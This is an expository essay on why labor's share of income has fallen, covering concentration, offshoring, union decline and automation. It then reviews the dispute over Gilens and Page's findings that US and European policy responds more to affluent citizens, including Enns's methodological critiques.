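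Weaker competition may not have caused the rise. Autor and colleagues found faster productivity growth in the industries that became more concentrated, and similar trends in Europe, where regulators have been tougher on large companies. Other studies find that concentration has risen nationally but fallen locally, because a national chain that opens a store often competes with a small local monopoly. Grossman and Oberfield suggest that technology and market power may both be to blame, since software and automation help large firms the most and can give them the power to raise prices.

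### Offshoring and imports

A company can also replace its workers with cheaper ones abroad. If it moves its most labor-intensive production, its remaining operations at home have a lower labor share. Michael Elsby and co-authors found that labor shares fell more between 1993 and 2010 in US industries where import competition grew more. Chang Sun estimated that easier investment by multinational firms lowered the average country's labor share by 1.2 percentage points in the early 2000s, because these firms brought capital-intensive methods and drove smaller local firms out of business.

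The evidence that trade is the main cause is weak. Autor and colleagues found that manufacturing industries more exposed to trade shocks lost jobs, but their labor shares did not fall more than those of other manufacturers. The share also fell in wholesale trade and utilities, which face little foreign competition. Karabarbounis adds that if production had simply moved to countries with plentiful labor, the labor share in those countries should have risen, but it fell in China, India and Mexico.

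However, an employer who could credibly threaten to move production abroad may win pay concessions from workers without moving. Import figures would not show this effect.

### Weaker worker power

Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argue in *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity* (2020) that US workers lost much of their ability to claim a part of company profits. Many workers earn more than similar people elsewhere because they belong to a union or work for a large company or in a high-paying industry. Economists call this extra pay a rent. Stansbury and Summers estimate that total labor rents at nonfinancial corporations fell from 12 percent of net value added in the early 1980s to 6 percent in the 2010s, enough to explain the entire fall in these companies' net labor share.

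Private-sector union membership fell from about a third of workers in the 1950s to 6 percent in 2019. The wage premium for union members over similar workers also shrank, from roughly 23 percent in 1982 to 16 percent in 2019, and the premium for working at a large firm fell by about a third. Stansbury and Summers mostly blame weaker labor law, a minimum wage that fell behind inflation, and pressure from shareholders to cut labor costs, including by outsourcing jobs such as cleaning. They give globalization and technology a smaller role because union membership fell at similar rates in industries with and without foreign competition, and fell much further in the United States than in many countries with access to the same technology.

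Weaker worker bargaining power, unlike rising market power, also fits the fact that US unemployment was below 5 percent for nearly half of the years from 1997 to 2019 without a surge in inflation. Employers who can hold down pay more easily have a reason to hire more people, whereas a monopolist usually produces less and hires fewer. Across 51 industries, falling labor rents predicted falling labor shares better than rising concentration did.

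The main problem with the worker-power explanation is that it fits other countries less well than the United States. Karabarbounis notes that the labor share also fell in Austria, Belgium and Scandinavia, where collective bargaining still covers most workers. It also fell in Canada, Korea and Spain, even though they raised their minimum wages relative to typical pay. Weaker worker power may therefore explain much of the US decline without being the common cause Karabarbounis is looking for.

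Autor and colleagues found that labor's share barely fell at the average firm, which is another problem for the worker-power explanation, since a loss of power among workers everywhere should have lowered it there. Stansbury and Summers consider the two accounts compatible. Both could hold if workers lost the most power at big companies, where the pay premium shrank and where a given loss has the greatest effect on the national labor share.

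The effect of unions on the labor share also depends on s, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. In a model by Samuel Bentolila and Gilles Saint-Paul, employers are free to hire fewer people when a union raises pay. Unions then raise the labor share only if s is below 1, because above 1 firms replace so much labor that the wage bill shrinks as a share of output. Cheaper capital lowers the labor share only if s is above 1, so in simple models no single value of s allows both weaker unions and cheaper capital to explain the decline. Stansbury and Summers partly avoid this problem, because a union that bargains over profits can raise pay without making it costlier to hire one more worker.

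### Why the estimates add up to too much

Studies attribute half of the decline in the labor share to cheaper capital, half or more to higher markups, and, in the United States, all of it to weaker worker power. These shares add up to more than the whole decline, so they cannot all be right as separate contributions. Grossman and Oberfield give several reasons for this. One is that many studies compare industries or regions, which shows where workers lost more but misses wage changes that affect everyone. Another is that researchers may publish explanations for a decline more readily than evidence of forces pushing the other way.

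Some of these causes can be stages of the same process. A retailer might adopt expensive logistics software, take customers from smaller rivals, raise its markup and then refuse to deal with a union. One researcher would attribute the resulting fall in the labor share to technology, another to concentration and a third to workers' loss of power. Technological change could also have weakened unions by giving skilled workers better opportunities on their own and less reason to bargain alongside others.

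Karabarbounis prefers a common technological cause, which is reasonable for the world as a whole. In the United States, the evidence for lost worker power is more direct than the evidence for technology. Researchers can observe the disappearing pay premiums, but they usually have to infer technology's effect from what other causes leave unexplained.

### Can a falling labor share raise wages?

David Autor and B.N. Kausik argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a declining labor share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. The average hourly wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per hour, so wages rise if automation increases output per hour enough to outweigh the fall in the labor share.

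The standard formula illustrates this when s is 1. Suppose automation raises a from 0.40 to 0.45, so the labor share falls from 60 to 55 percent. If K/L is 1, output does not change and the wage falls from 0.60 to 0.55. If K/L is 20, the economy has plenty of capital to use in the newly automated tasks, so output per worker rises from 3.31 to 3.85 and the wage rises from 1.99 to 2.12.

Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling capital and labor doubles output, the wage-maximizing labor share depends only on capital per hour of work. If the actual share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises the average wage. They estimate that the share is above that level in all twelve industrial economies they studied. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the labor share (from 60 to 59.4 percent, for example) would raise the average wage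 by 2.4 percent, and that the falling share contributed about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other eleven countries taken together, the labor share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate held back wage growth by about 6 percent.

The theorem is sound, but the estimates depend on an arbitrary choice of units. With s at 1, automation raises output in the formula only if K/L is greater than 1, which depends on the unit used to measure capital. The paper measures capital in dollars or euros per hour of work. Suppose a country has a labor share of 60 percent and $200 of capital for every hour its people work in a year, so that K/L is 200. The main part of the paper's equation then implies that a 1 percent fall in the labor share raises wages by about 2.2 percent. Measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars makes K/L 0.2, and the same calculation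 implies that wages fall by about 2 percent. The equation also has a smaller correction term, but re-estimating it in the new units is unlikely to undo such a large change. The paper's estimates of the elasticity also depend on the choice of units. Automation can raise wages while lowering the labor share, but the paper does not reliably show that this holds in twelve countries.

Autor and Kausik also note limits to their result, which assumes that firms compete and that new technology or more capital drives the decline. They expect the falling labor share to lower wages directly if firms have instead gained market power or found ways to extract rents. Autor's earlier research on superstar firms attributes much of the US decline to companies with high markups, so the reassuring result may not apply to a good part of the decline so far. Average pay can also rise while workers in particular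 sectors lose out. And because a few people own most of the capital, a lower labor share widens inequality even when wages rise. Autor and Kausik cite Norway's public investment fund, which holds the country's oil profits on behalf of its citizens, as an example of how broader ownership could help.

In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), better AI raises wages unless it can replace labor much more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates are based mostly on earlier machines, and AI that could do most jobs might well replace labor that easily.

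### Being paid less and being needed less

Workers' share of income, their pay and their ability to withhold something others need can move separately. In the first example, with s at 1.25, the labor share fell by 3.4 points while pay rose by 26 percent. The same formula gives a rough estimate of output if everyone stopped working. Machines alone could produce about 1 percent of normal output before the economy doubled its capital, and 1.5 percent afterwards. Workers as a whole could still nearly halt the economy, although their share of income had fallen. If s were 5, far above the estimates for today's economies, machines alone could produce 46 percent of normal output after the same doubling. The elasticity is therefore a better indicator of how much an economy needs its workers than the labor share is.

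Most people bargain alone or in small groups, and their leverage depends on how easily they can be replaced. An office building needs cleaning, but a cleaner who quits has little effect if someone else will take the job at the same pay. A union changes this by getting all the cleaners to stop work together. When the union disappears, the cleaners lose bargaining power even though the building needs as much cleaning as before.

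Lost union power may still reduce people's political influence, but through a different mechanism than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. Automation fits their account best. Offshoring fits it partly, because a government may come to depend less on its own citizens' work while companies still depend on workers abroad. The table shows what each cause implies by itself, though they often occur together.

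| Cause of a lower labor share | Likely effect on pay | Lost bargaining power? | Need for the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper capital, if s is above 1 | Rises on average | Not necessarily | Slightly lower, unless s is very high |
| Automation of tasks | Falls for some workers, may rise for others | Yes, for people whose tasks machines take over | Lower in those tasks |
| Growth of superstar firms | Unclear | Not necessarily | Fewer workers per dollar of sales |
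| Higher markups | Falls, because prices rise faster than wages | No | Largely unchanged |
| Offshoring | Falls for workers whose jobs can move | Yes, if the employer can credibly relocate | Lower at home, higher abroad |
| Weaker unions and labor law | Falls | Yes | Unchanged |

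## Measuring whose preferences policy follows in the United States

Workers can lose bargaining power with their employers without losing influence over their government. To measure this influence, researchers compare what people in different income groups told pollsters they wanted with what the government then did. The best-known American work of this kind is by the political scientist Martin Gilens, in a 2005 article and the book *Affluence and Influence* (2012), and he later extended it with Benjamin Page. Gilens concluded that when income groups disagree, federal policy responds to the affluent and is "virtually unrelated" to what low- and middle-income people want. More than 8,250 academic works have cited this research. However, Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that Gilens's data cannot support his conclusion.

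### Gilens's data

Gilens started with 1,863 questions from national polls between 1981 and 2002, each about whether people supported a particular policy change. He dropped 84 because the government had adopted the change only in part, which left 1,779. For each question, he estimated support at the 10th percentile of income (the poor, for short), the 50th (the middle) and the 90th (the affluent). Because the polls used different income brackets, he fitted a curve of support against income across all respondents and read the three values off it. He then checked whether the change took effect within four years.

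Studies like this one estimate an equation that Enns writes as

policy = α + β × preferences + e

The slope, β, measures policy responsiveness, or how much the chance of adoption rises as support rises. The intercept, α, is the chance of adoption when nobody supports a proposal, and e stands for everything else that affects the outcome. If a government adopted 10 percent of the proposals that nobody wanted and 60 percent of those that everybody wanted, α would be 10 and β would be 0.5.

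Gilens's slopes use log-odds instead of percentages. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and using it keeps predictions between 0 and 100 percent. Across all questions, the slope was 0.31 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent. When support rises from 20 to 80 percent, the odds of adoption become nearly four times as high if the rise is among the affluent, and a little more than twice as high if it is among the poor. Even the most popular proposals rarely had a better than even chance of being adopted.

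The groups mostly wanted the same things, so these slopes do not show whom the government listened to. Support among the affluent correlated at 0.84 with support among the poor and at 0.94 with support in the middle. Even if officials had listened only to the affluent, policy would have appeared to respond to the poor.

Gilens therefore looked separately at questions where two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. On the 723 questions where the poor and the affluent differed this much, the slope was 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. As support among the affluent rose from 20 to 80 percent, the chance of adoption rose from about 20 to 47 percent, while the same rise among the poor raised it only from 34 to 35 percent. On the 322 questions where the middle and the affluent differed this much, the slope was −0.01 for the middle and 0.47 for the affluent. Gilens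 wrote that even people at the 70th percentile appeared as powerless as poorer Americans when they disagreed with the affluent.

### One equation for all the groups

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page used all 1,779 questions and put support from the middle, whom they call average citizens, into the same equation as support from the affluent and from 43 organized interest groups. The equation estimates how much each one's support matters when the others' support stays the same.

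| | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with the others in the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens (50th percentile) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent (90th percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens' preferences seem to influence policy when considered alone, but their coefficient falls almost to zero when the equation also includes the preferences of the affluent. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy. The full equation explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, so it leaves out most of what determines whether a proposal is adopted.

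These coefficients are corrected for survey errors that affect all income groups at once, such as a loaded question that inflates support among rich and poor alike. Without the correction, the coefficient was −0.93 for average citizens and 1.66 for the affluent. The negative coefficient would mean that a proposal became less likely to pass as average citizens' support for it rose, which Gilens and Page considered implausible and attributed to these errors. To estimate the errors, Gilens found 161 sets of questions in which pollsters had asked about the same policy in different words within a year. If two groups' answers moved together more closely within one version of a question than across versions, he counted the difference as shared error. For the middle and the affluent, this was 17 percent of the covariance (the extent to which their support moves together), and Gilens and Page removed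 it before estimating the coefficients.

Enns cites simulations by Omar Bashir as one sign that Gilens and Page's method is unreliable. Bashir created artificial data in which average citizens had a substantial coefficient of 0.41, and reported that the method estimated it as near zero more than 20 percent of the time. Gilens replied that Bashir had kept only about 5 percent of the artificial datasets, and that in these the link between average citizens' preferences and policy was unusually weak. Bashir had also converted the simulated outcome to a yes or no, which shrank the coefficients further. Without these two steps, estimates near zero appeared in less than 1 percent of the datasets. Gilens's reply largely answers the simulations, but both sides took the 17 percent correction for granted.

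Enns argues that this correction is too large. Polls of different people vary by chance, opinions sometimes change within a year, and two wordings can ask about different things. One pair of questions concerned companies that violate people's privacy. Support for putting such companies out of business was 13 to 16 points lower in every income group than support for making the violations a crime. Gilens's method treats this gap as shared error, but people may simply have preferred the milder penalty.

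A smaller correction would not obviously make average citizens look more influential, since their coefficient is strongly negative with no correction at all. The bigger problem is that the results are too unstable to be good evidence of any income group's influence. Enns tried 3,744 combinations of smaller corrections in an equation with all three income groups. In 12 percent of them, the poor or the middle had a positive and statistically significant coefficient, and more than half gave either that result or a significantly negative one. When Enns corrected for random survey error instead of shared error, the coefficients reversed, to 0.98 for average citizens and −0.18 for the affluent. Correcting for both gave −10.02 and 11.14. Only the coefficient for interest groups stayed positive and fairly steady, between 0.45 and 0.55.

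### Getting a policy without having influence

In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns accepted Gilens's estimates but questioned how much they matter in practice. Suppose 72 percent of middle-income people and 60 percent of the affluent want more school funding, while 52 percent of middle-income people and 40 percent of the affluent want a higher minimum wage. The groups differ by 12 points on both policies, but each prefers school funding. A government that listened to only one group would put school funding first, whichever group it was, and the other group would get its first choice by luck, which Enns calls coincidental representation.

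Gilens's data look much like this example. Even on questions where support in the middle and support among the affluent differed by more than 10 points, the two had a correlation of 0.68. Enns calculated what would have happened if the government had ignored the affluent and responded to the middle as strongly as Gilens found it responded to the affluent, with a slope of 0.47. For about 66 percent of these policies, the predicted chance of adoption fell within the margin of error of the prediction based on affluent preferences.

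That overlap is limited evidence because the margin of error is wide. The slope of 0.47 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.82. A comparison of strong partisans makes the calculation more credible by showing that the method can detect large differences. In polls from 1999 to 2002, when Republicans held most of the power in Washington, policy followed the preferences of strong Republicans with a slope of 0.79 and those of strong Democrats with a slope of 0.10. If the government had responded to strong Democrats instead, 76 percent of the predictions on disputed policies would have fallen outside the margin of error.

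Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that influence and congruence are different. He and Page had already written that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but as "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory". Enns's argument explains why middle-income voters might not rebel, but does not show that they have any influence. The participation argument depends on influence, since people who get good policies only because the affluent want them too have no protection if the affluent change their minds.

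Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), counted how often each group got its way. Majorities of the middle and the affluent were on the same side of 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, or 90 percent. On the other 185, the affluent got the outcome they wanted 98 times and the middle 87 times, or 53 against 47 percent. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Where the groups differed by at least 10 points, the affluent won 56 times out of 101.

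Blocking a change is easier than making one, so Branham and colleagues also compared adoption rates. The government adopted 37 percent of the changes that only the affluent supported and 26 percent of those that only the middle supported. They report this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.05), but a standard two-sided test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.09. The poor did worse than either group, mainly because the middle and the affluent blocked many of the policies the poor favored.

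Some of the affluent's victories over the middle were liberal. Among the changes they won over the middle's objections, 15 were conservative and 8 were liberal, including wider access to the abortion pill RU-486. They also blocked 11 conservative changes that the middle wanted, and the middle never won a conservative change that the affluent opposed.

### How selecting disagreements can mislead

Enns's 2026 paper goes further than the earlier one by questioning whether Gilens's main finding is real. The problem is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data weakens, disappears or reverses when researchers combine the parts.

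Choosing only questions with a preference gap splits the policies into two sets, those the affluent like more and those the poor like more. Support among the poor tends to be low in the first set and high in the second. If the affluent like a policy at least 10 points more, for example, support among the poor cannot be above 90 percent. The government also adopts the policies the affluent like more at a higher rate. On a graph of adoption against support among the poor, this difference raises the left side and lowers the right side, which flattens the line through all the points. On the graph for the affluent, it raises the right side and makes the line steeper.

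Six invented policies illustrate how this can happen. The affluent like the first three more, and the poor like the last three more.

- In world A, the government listens only to the affluent. The chance of adoption, in percent, is 10 + 0.5 × affluent support.
- In world B, it listens to both groups equally, and the chance is 0.25 × the sum of their support.
- World C is the same as world B, except that the policies the affluent like more get an extra 20 points for some other reason, such as support from business.

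| Support among the poor (%) | Support among the affluent (%) | Adoption in A (%) | Adoption in B (%) | Adoption in C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 30 | 15 | 35 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 25 | 45 |
| 60 | 80 | 50 | 35 | 55 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 60 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 | 60 | 40 | 35 | 35 |

Each of the methods in this dispute gives the following results:

| Method | World A | World B | World C |
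|---|---|---|---|
| Slope within each half of the list, for either group | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Slope across all six policies, poor | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Slope across all six policies, affluent | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Both groups in one equation, poor | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Both groups in one equation, affluent | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| How often the affluent win when majorities disagree | 55% | 50% | 60% |

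Gilens's method corresponds to the slopes across all six policies. It correctly shows equal influence in world B and unequal influence in world A, although it gives the poor some influence there when they have none. It wrongly shows unequal influence in world C, where the government listens equally to both groups but the slopes are 0.09 and 0.64, not far from the 0.02 and 0.46 in Gilens's data.

Putting both groups in one equation recovers the true influence exactly in worlds A and B. In world C it gives the poor a negative coefficient, much like the implausible one that Gilens and Page got before their correction. Real polls are much noisier than these invented figures, and because the groups agree so often, small errors can change the coefficients greatly.

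The win rates barely differ between the worlds. In world A, where only the affluent count, they still win only 55 percent of the time, because the government rejects most proposals whoever supports them. Majorities of the affluent and the middle disagree on two of the six policies. The affluent have a 40 percent chance of getting the one they want and a 70 percent chance of stopping the one they oppose, which averages 55 percent. With 185 disagreements, the 53 percent that Branham and colleagues found has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points, so it fits both a government that listens to the two groups equally and one that ignores the middle entirely. The counts do show that affluent Americans often failed to get what they wanted.

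Slopes within each half cannot distinguish the worlds. In world A, support among the poor has no effect, yet its slope is 0.5 in both halves because it rises in step with support among the affluent.

### Three tests on the real data

Enns first tested the argument by simulation. The 1,000 artificial datasets had the same averages and correlations as Gilens's data, but in them the poor and the affluent had equal influence, with a true slope of 0.164 each. As in the real data, policies that the affluent liked more had a higher starting level. Gilens's method gave typical slopes of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens found.

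For the second test, Enns discarded policies from the real data until the two sets had matching distributions of support. The third test kept all the policies but gave each set its own intercept. Both remove the distortion, and both change the results:

| Group | Gilens's slope | With matched sets | With separate intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, where they differ from the affluent | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
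| Affluent, where they differ from the poor | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Middle, where it differs from the affluent | −0.01 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Affluent, where they differ from the middle | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The 0.25 for the middle is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The other adjusted slopes are, and the poor no longer appear powerless.

Enns also shows that Gilens's method gives strange results for other groups. Nolan Kopkin and Andrew Roberts used it to compare men and women and found a slope of 0.02 for women. In a similar analysis, Ruben Mathisen found a negative slope, as if women's support for a policy made it less likely to pass. These results are hard to believe, since women are more than half of the population and vote more than men. With separate intercepts, both studies' data give clearly positive slopes for women. Independents and Democrats also seem to have no influence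 under Gilens's method, but their slopes are positive after the same adjustment.

Some researchers use the gap between affluent and poor support for a policy as a variable in the equation. If the equation contains only that gap, it forces the two groups to have equal and opposite effects, which assumes the conclusion. When Enns simulated a government that responded equally to both groups, this method still found a significant difference 31 percent of the time.

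Enns acknowledges that none of this shows policy responds equally to rich and poor. In another set of simulations, only the affluent had influence, yet after matching, the slopes were 0.31 for the poor and 0.32 for the affluent. When only the poor had influence, both slopes were 0.31. The adjusted slopes therefore look the same whether policy responds to one group or both, just as they do within each half of the invented list. This means Enns's adjustments can hide real inequality, although Gilens's method can also find inequality where there is none. Enns concludes that the groups' preferences are too similar for these data to settle the question.

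### What the different starting levels mean

The intercepts are still informative. By Enns's estimates, a proposal that half of the affluent supported had about a 38 percent chance of adoption if the affluent liked it more than the poor did, and about 24 percent if they liked it less. In the invented example, only world C has this pattern. In world A, adoption depends only on affluent support, so the chance would be the same in both halves. In world B, it would be lower in the half that the affluent like more, because fewer of the poor support those policies.

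The real data therefore resemble world C, in which something besides the two groups' support helps the proposals that the affluent like more. This does not show whom the government listens to, because all six adoption rates in world C would be the same if the government ignored the poor, set the chance of adoption at 5 + 0.5 × affluent support, and added 10 points for policies that the affluent like more. The shared survey errors that Gilens and Page suspected could also produce this pattern, even if the proposals that the affluent like more got no extra help.

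In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, a published exchange with Enns, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked about the intercepts. He noted that proposals pass more often when the affluent like them more than others do, and that this is close to what people already took from Gilens. He also doubted that readers had ever understood "politicians listen to rich people, not you" to mean that everyone else has no influence.

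Enns replied that many people do take the claim literally, and that if politicians ignored most voters, the public could do nothing about it. He also thinks the intercepts point to a different mechanism. Officials do not know the difference between affluent and poor support for each proposal, and it would be odd for them to reward that difference instead of looking for policies with broad support. Enns cites Robert Erikson's suggestion that the proposals poorer people prefer face a harder political environment, including opposition from organized interests and politicians.

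Enns doubts that the higher starting level is even an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. This proposal's estimated chance of adoption is higher because the affluent disliked it less than the poor did, but 83 percent of the affluent did not support it and would not have welcomed its adoption. The same is true of supplying weapons to China in 1981, which 24 percent of the affluent and 12 percent of the poor supported.

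These examples show that the affluent do not always gain, but the poor are still at a disadvantage. By Enns's estimates, a proposal that half of the poor supported had about a 45 percent chance of being adopted if the affluent liked it more than the poor did, and a 20 percent chance if the affluent liked it less. For example, 81 percent of the affluent supported financial aid for college students, and the same share supported ending a tax penalty on married couples. Among the poor, 94 percent supported the financial aid and 52 percent supported the tax change, yet by these estimates the tax change was more likely to be adopted. Whatever the reason, proposals were less likely to be adopted when the poor supported them more than the affluent did, which is a form of political inequality even if officials never compared the two groups.

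Gelman described another way such a pattern could arise. He and colleagues had found in earlier voting research that the political differences between Republican and Democratic states had more to do with the views of higher-income voters than with those of lower-income voters. Politicians' positions could therefore match the views of richer constituents more closely even if politicians paid those constituents no special attention.

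### The public as a whole

Since the data cannot separate the income groups, Enns also estimated how policy responds to the public as a whole. The equation includes the positions of interest groups, which correlate little with public opinion and so are easier to separate from it. With every measure on a scale from 0 to 1, the coefficient is 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups, and 1.11 for unions and other mass-membership groups. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant. After a correction for random survey error, the coefficient for the public is nearly twice that for business groups.

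This is good evidence against the idea that policy simply follows organized business, but it does not show that ordinary people have influence. The public includes the affluent, and support among the whole public has a correlation of 0.95 with support among the affluent, so it would predict policy very well even if the government listened only to the affluent. In the invented example, the slope for the average of the two groups is 0.5 in all three worlds, including the one where the government ignores the poor.

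### The very rich are missing from the data

In 2022, a household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn that much together. Such families may be comfortable, but they do not give enough to political campaigns to explain why policy would follow their preferences and ignore nearly everyone else's. Page and Gilens acknowledged in a 2017 book that much of the influence they had found probably belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires.

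Ordinary polls include too few very rich people to measure their preferences reliably. One of the few surveys of this group covered wealthy people in the Chicago area, half of whom had at least $7.5 million. Enns compared their answers with the general public's on 66 policy questions and found a correlation of 0.67. The correlation between middle-income and affluent Americans is 0.94, so the very rich disagree with ordinary Americans far more than the affluent do.

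The opinions of the affluent are a poor substitute for those of the very rich. If the opinions of the middle have a correlation of 0.94 with those of the affluent and 0.67 with those of the very rich, the correlation between the affluent and the very rich can be at most about 0.88, so the affluent must be closer to the middle than to the very rich. This calculation combines different sets of questions and a local survey, so the exact limit is uncertain, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion is probably right.

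Gelman and Enns agree that influence probably rises steeply between the 90th percentile and the very top. The very rich could partly explain why proposals that the affluent like more have a better chance of being adopted. If the very rich favor many of the same proposals as the affluent and have the means to promote them, policy would seem to follow families at the 90th percentile even if those families had no more influence than anyone else. Gilens's data would also miss any influence the very rich have over which proposals come up, since pollsters are unlikely to ask about a policy that never reaches public debate.

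## Unequal responsiveness in other democracies and over time

Researchers who repeated Gilens's approach in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden found much the same tilt in policy toward the affluent as he found in the United States, and by some measures a stronger one. Campaigns in the United States are expensive and rely on private money, unions are weak, and incomes are more unequal than in most rich democracies. If these conditions explained the tilt, governments in northern Europe should respond to rich and poor more evenly.

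### Four European countries

*Representing the rich* (Schakel 2020) matched 291 Dutch survey questions from 1979 to 2012 with what the government did in the four years after each survey. Policy generally followed public opinion, but followed the opinions of wealthier people much more closely. Lea Elsässer and co-authors reported similar results for Germany, Ruben Mathisen for Norway and Mikael Persson for Sweden.

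Mathisen and colleagues (2023), in *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe*, pooled the four datasets, which together cover 1,958 proposals. The Norwegian and Swedish data go back to the 1960s, the Dutch data to the early 1980s and the German data only to 1998. Like Gilens, they compared the poor, the middle and the affluent, but counted a proposal as adopted only if it took effect within two years. A four-year limit gave very similar results.

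Across the four countries, the slope was about half as large for the middle as for the affluent, and about a quarter as large for the poor. In Germany and Sweden, the slopes for the poor and the middle were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Norway was more like the United States, with policy responding to every group but more strongly to richer ones. On proposals where the affluent differed from the poor or the middle by at least 10 percentage points, responsiveness to the less affluent group disappeared.

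By this measure the bias is larger in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden than in the United States, but the ranking is uncertain because the surveys differ. The German questions all come from commercial pollsters, who tend to ask about changes that politicians are already discussing, while the Swedish questions all come from academic surveys.

In three of the four countries, the bias was smaller when Social Democrats and Greens held more of the cabinet. Sweden was the only one where a fully left-wing cabinet seemed to respond equally to the middle and the affluent. Norway showed the opposite pattern, with a bias toward the affluent only when the left governed. This reversal disappeared when Mathisen and colleagues looked only at the 681 proposals on economic and welfare policy across the four countries. On these issues, left-wing participation in government clearly reduced the bias in the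 Netherlands and Sweden but not in Germany, or in Norway, which had no reliable bias to reduce. López-Yagüe, in *The Median, the Partisan, and the Rich*, finds a sharper divide on social spending in 20 European countries from 1985 to 2018, with left governments following the preferences of lower-income groups and right governments following those of higher-income groups.

A idea close to the participation argument is that governments might favor the affluent because they need owners of capital to invest, and affluent people tend to want what those owners want. If so, the bias should be largest on economic policy, where investors have most at stake. Mathisen and colleagues found no sign of this in the pooled data, but the test is weak because people at the 90th percentile may not share the views of major investors.

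### The 2026 objection applied to Europe

Selecting proposals with a preference gap can make one group look powerless, a problem that Enns found in Gilens's work and that also affects much of this evidence. Enns names the Dutch and Norwegian studies among those that select proposals this way. The pooled chapter's finding of no responsiveness to the poor or the middle also rests on proposals selected this way.

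For its comparisons of countries and governments, the chapter instead uses the preference gap as a variable, together with support from the middle:

adoption = α + b × (affluent support − middle support) + c × middle support

Multiplied out, this becomes

adoption = α + b × affluent support + (c − b) × middle support

So b is the coefficient on affluent support in an equation that includes both groups' support. Mathisen and colleagues had already estimated that equation and found a negative coefficient for the middle, which they attributed to shared survey errors, as Gilens and Page had done. Rewriting the equation hides the implausible coefficient without removing its cause, a point Enns makes about this kind of model in general. A version that includes the gap between the affluent and the poor along with the middle's support has the further flaw of forcing the affluent and the poor to have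 equal and opposite effects.

The comparison of left and right governments also assumes that any influence the affluent lose under the left goes to the middle, because the equation lets the effect of the gap vary with the government but holds c fixed.

Enns reanalyzed income groups only in the American data, so nobody knows how much the same corrections would change the European slopes. The results still support the more modest claim that, at a given level of support from the middle, proposals in these countries were more likely to be adopted when the affluent liked them more. As in the United States, the affluent may have influenced policy directly, or something else may have helped the proposals they favored.

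### A slight edge in congruence

*The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell 2023) examines about 3,000 policy proposals, whether or not income groups disagreed about them. The proposals come from cross-national surveys of roughly two million people in 30 European countries between 1978 and 2017. The study checks whether each proposal had been adopted five years after the survey. When 70 percent of a group favored a change, the group's congruence score was 70 percent if the government adopted the change and 30 percent if it did not.

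Average congruence was 53.7 percent for the poorest fifth, 55.1 percent for the middle three fifths and 57.1 percent for the richest fifth. The rich did better than the poor on 64 percent of the proposals. In most countries the gap between rich and poor was between 2 and 5 points, which was smaller than the differences between countries.

A gap of three or four points seems hard to square with slopes that are several times larger for the affluent. But the two measures can diverge widely, as Gilens illustrated with 16 invented proposals, of which the government adopts four:

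| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals the group supports | 8 | 4 |
| Of these, adopted | 3 (38%) | 1 (25%) |
| Proposals the group opposes | 8 | 12 |
| Of these, adopted | 1 (13%) | 3 (25%) |
| Outcomes that match the group's wishes | 10 of 16 | 10 of 16 |

Both groups get the outcome they prefer equally often, but group A's support triples the chance of adoption, while group B's support makes no difference. Group B often gets its preferred outcome only because it opposes most changes and the government rejects most changes. A small gap in congruence can therefore exist alongside a large gap in influence. Persson and Sundell's own regressions on the same European data also show that policy follows the preferences of the rich more closely.

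The reverse error is possible too, since a congruence gap can appear without any difference in influence. On average, 51.3 percent of the poorest fifth and 48.0 percent of the richest fifth supported the proposed changes. If a government adopted a fifth of all proposals at random, congruence would still be about 2 points lower for the poor than for the rich, because the poor supported more of the changes, most of which would fail. Persson and Sundell acknowledge that the rich probably benefit from this bias toward the status quo. Persson had found the same pattern in Sweden, where income groups had similar views of the changes that governments adopted, but the poor were much more supportive of the ones that failed.

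The ranking of income groups depends on the measure. When majorities are counted, the middle does best. Its majority view matched the outcome 51 percent of the time, against 48 percent for the rich and 40 percent for the poor. Persson and Sundell put little weight on these figures, because a small change in a question's wording can push a group's support across the 50 percent line.

### Why the studies disagree

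Elkjær and Klitgaard (2021), in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, systematically reviewed the literature. They started with 1,561 possible studies and kept 25 that estimated responsiveness for at least two income groups, yielding 1,163 estimates. They compared the estimates for different groups within each statistical model and treated coefficients within 15 percent of each other as roughly equal.

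| Result | Rich compared with poor (308 comparisons) | Rich compared with middle (232 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy responds more to the rich | About two thirds | About 60% |
| Roughly equal | 5% | 15% |
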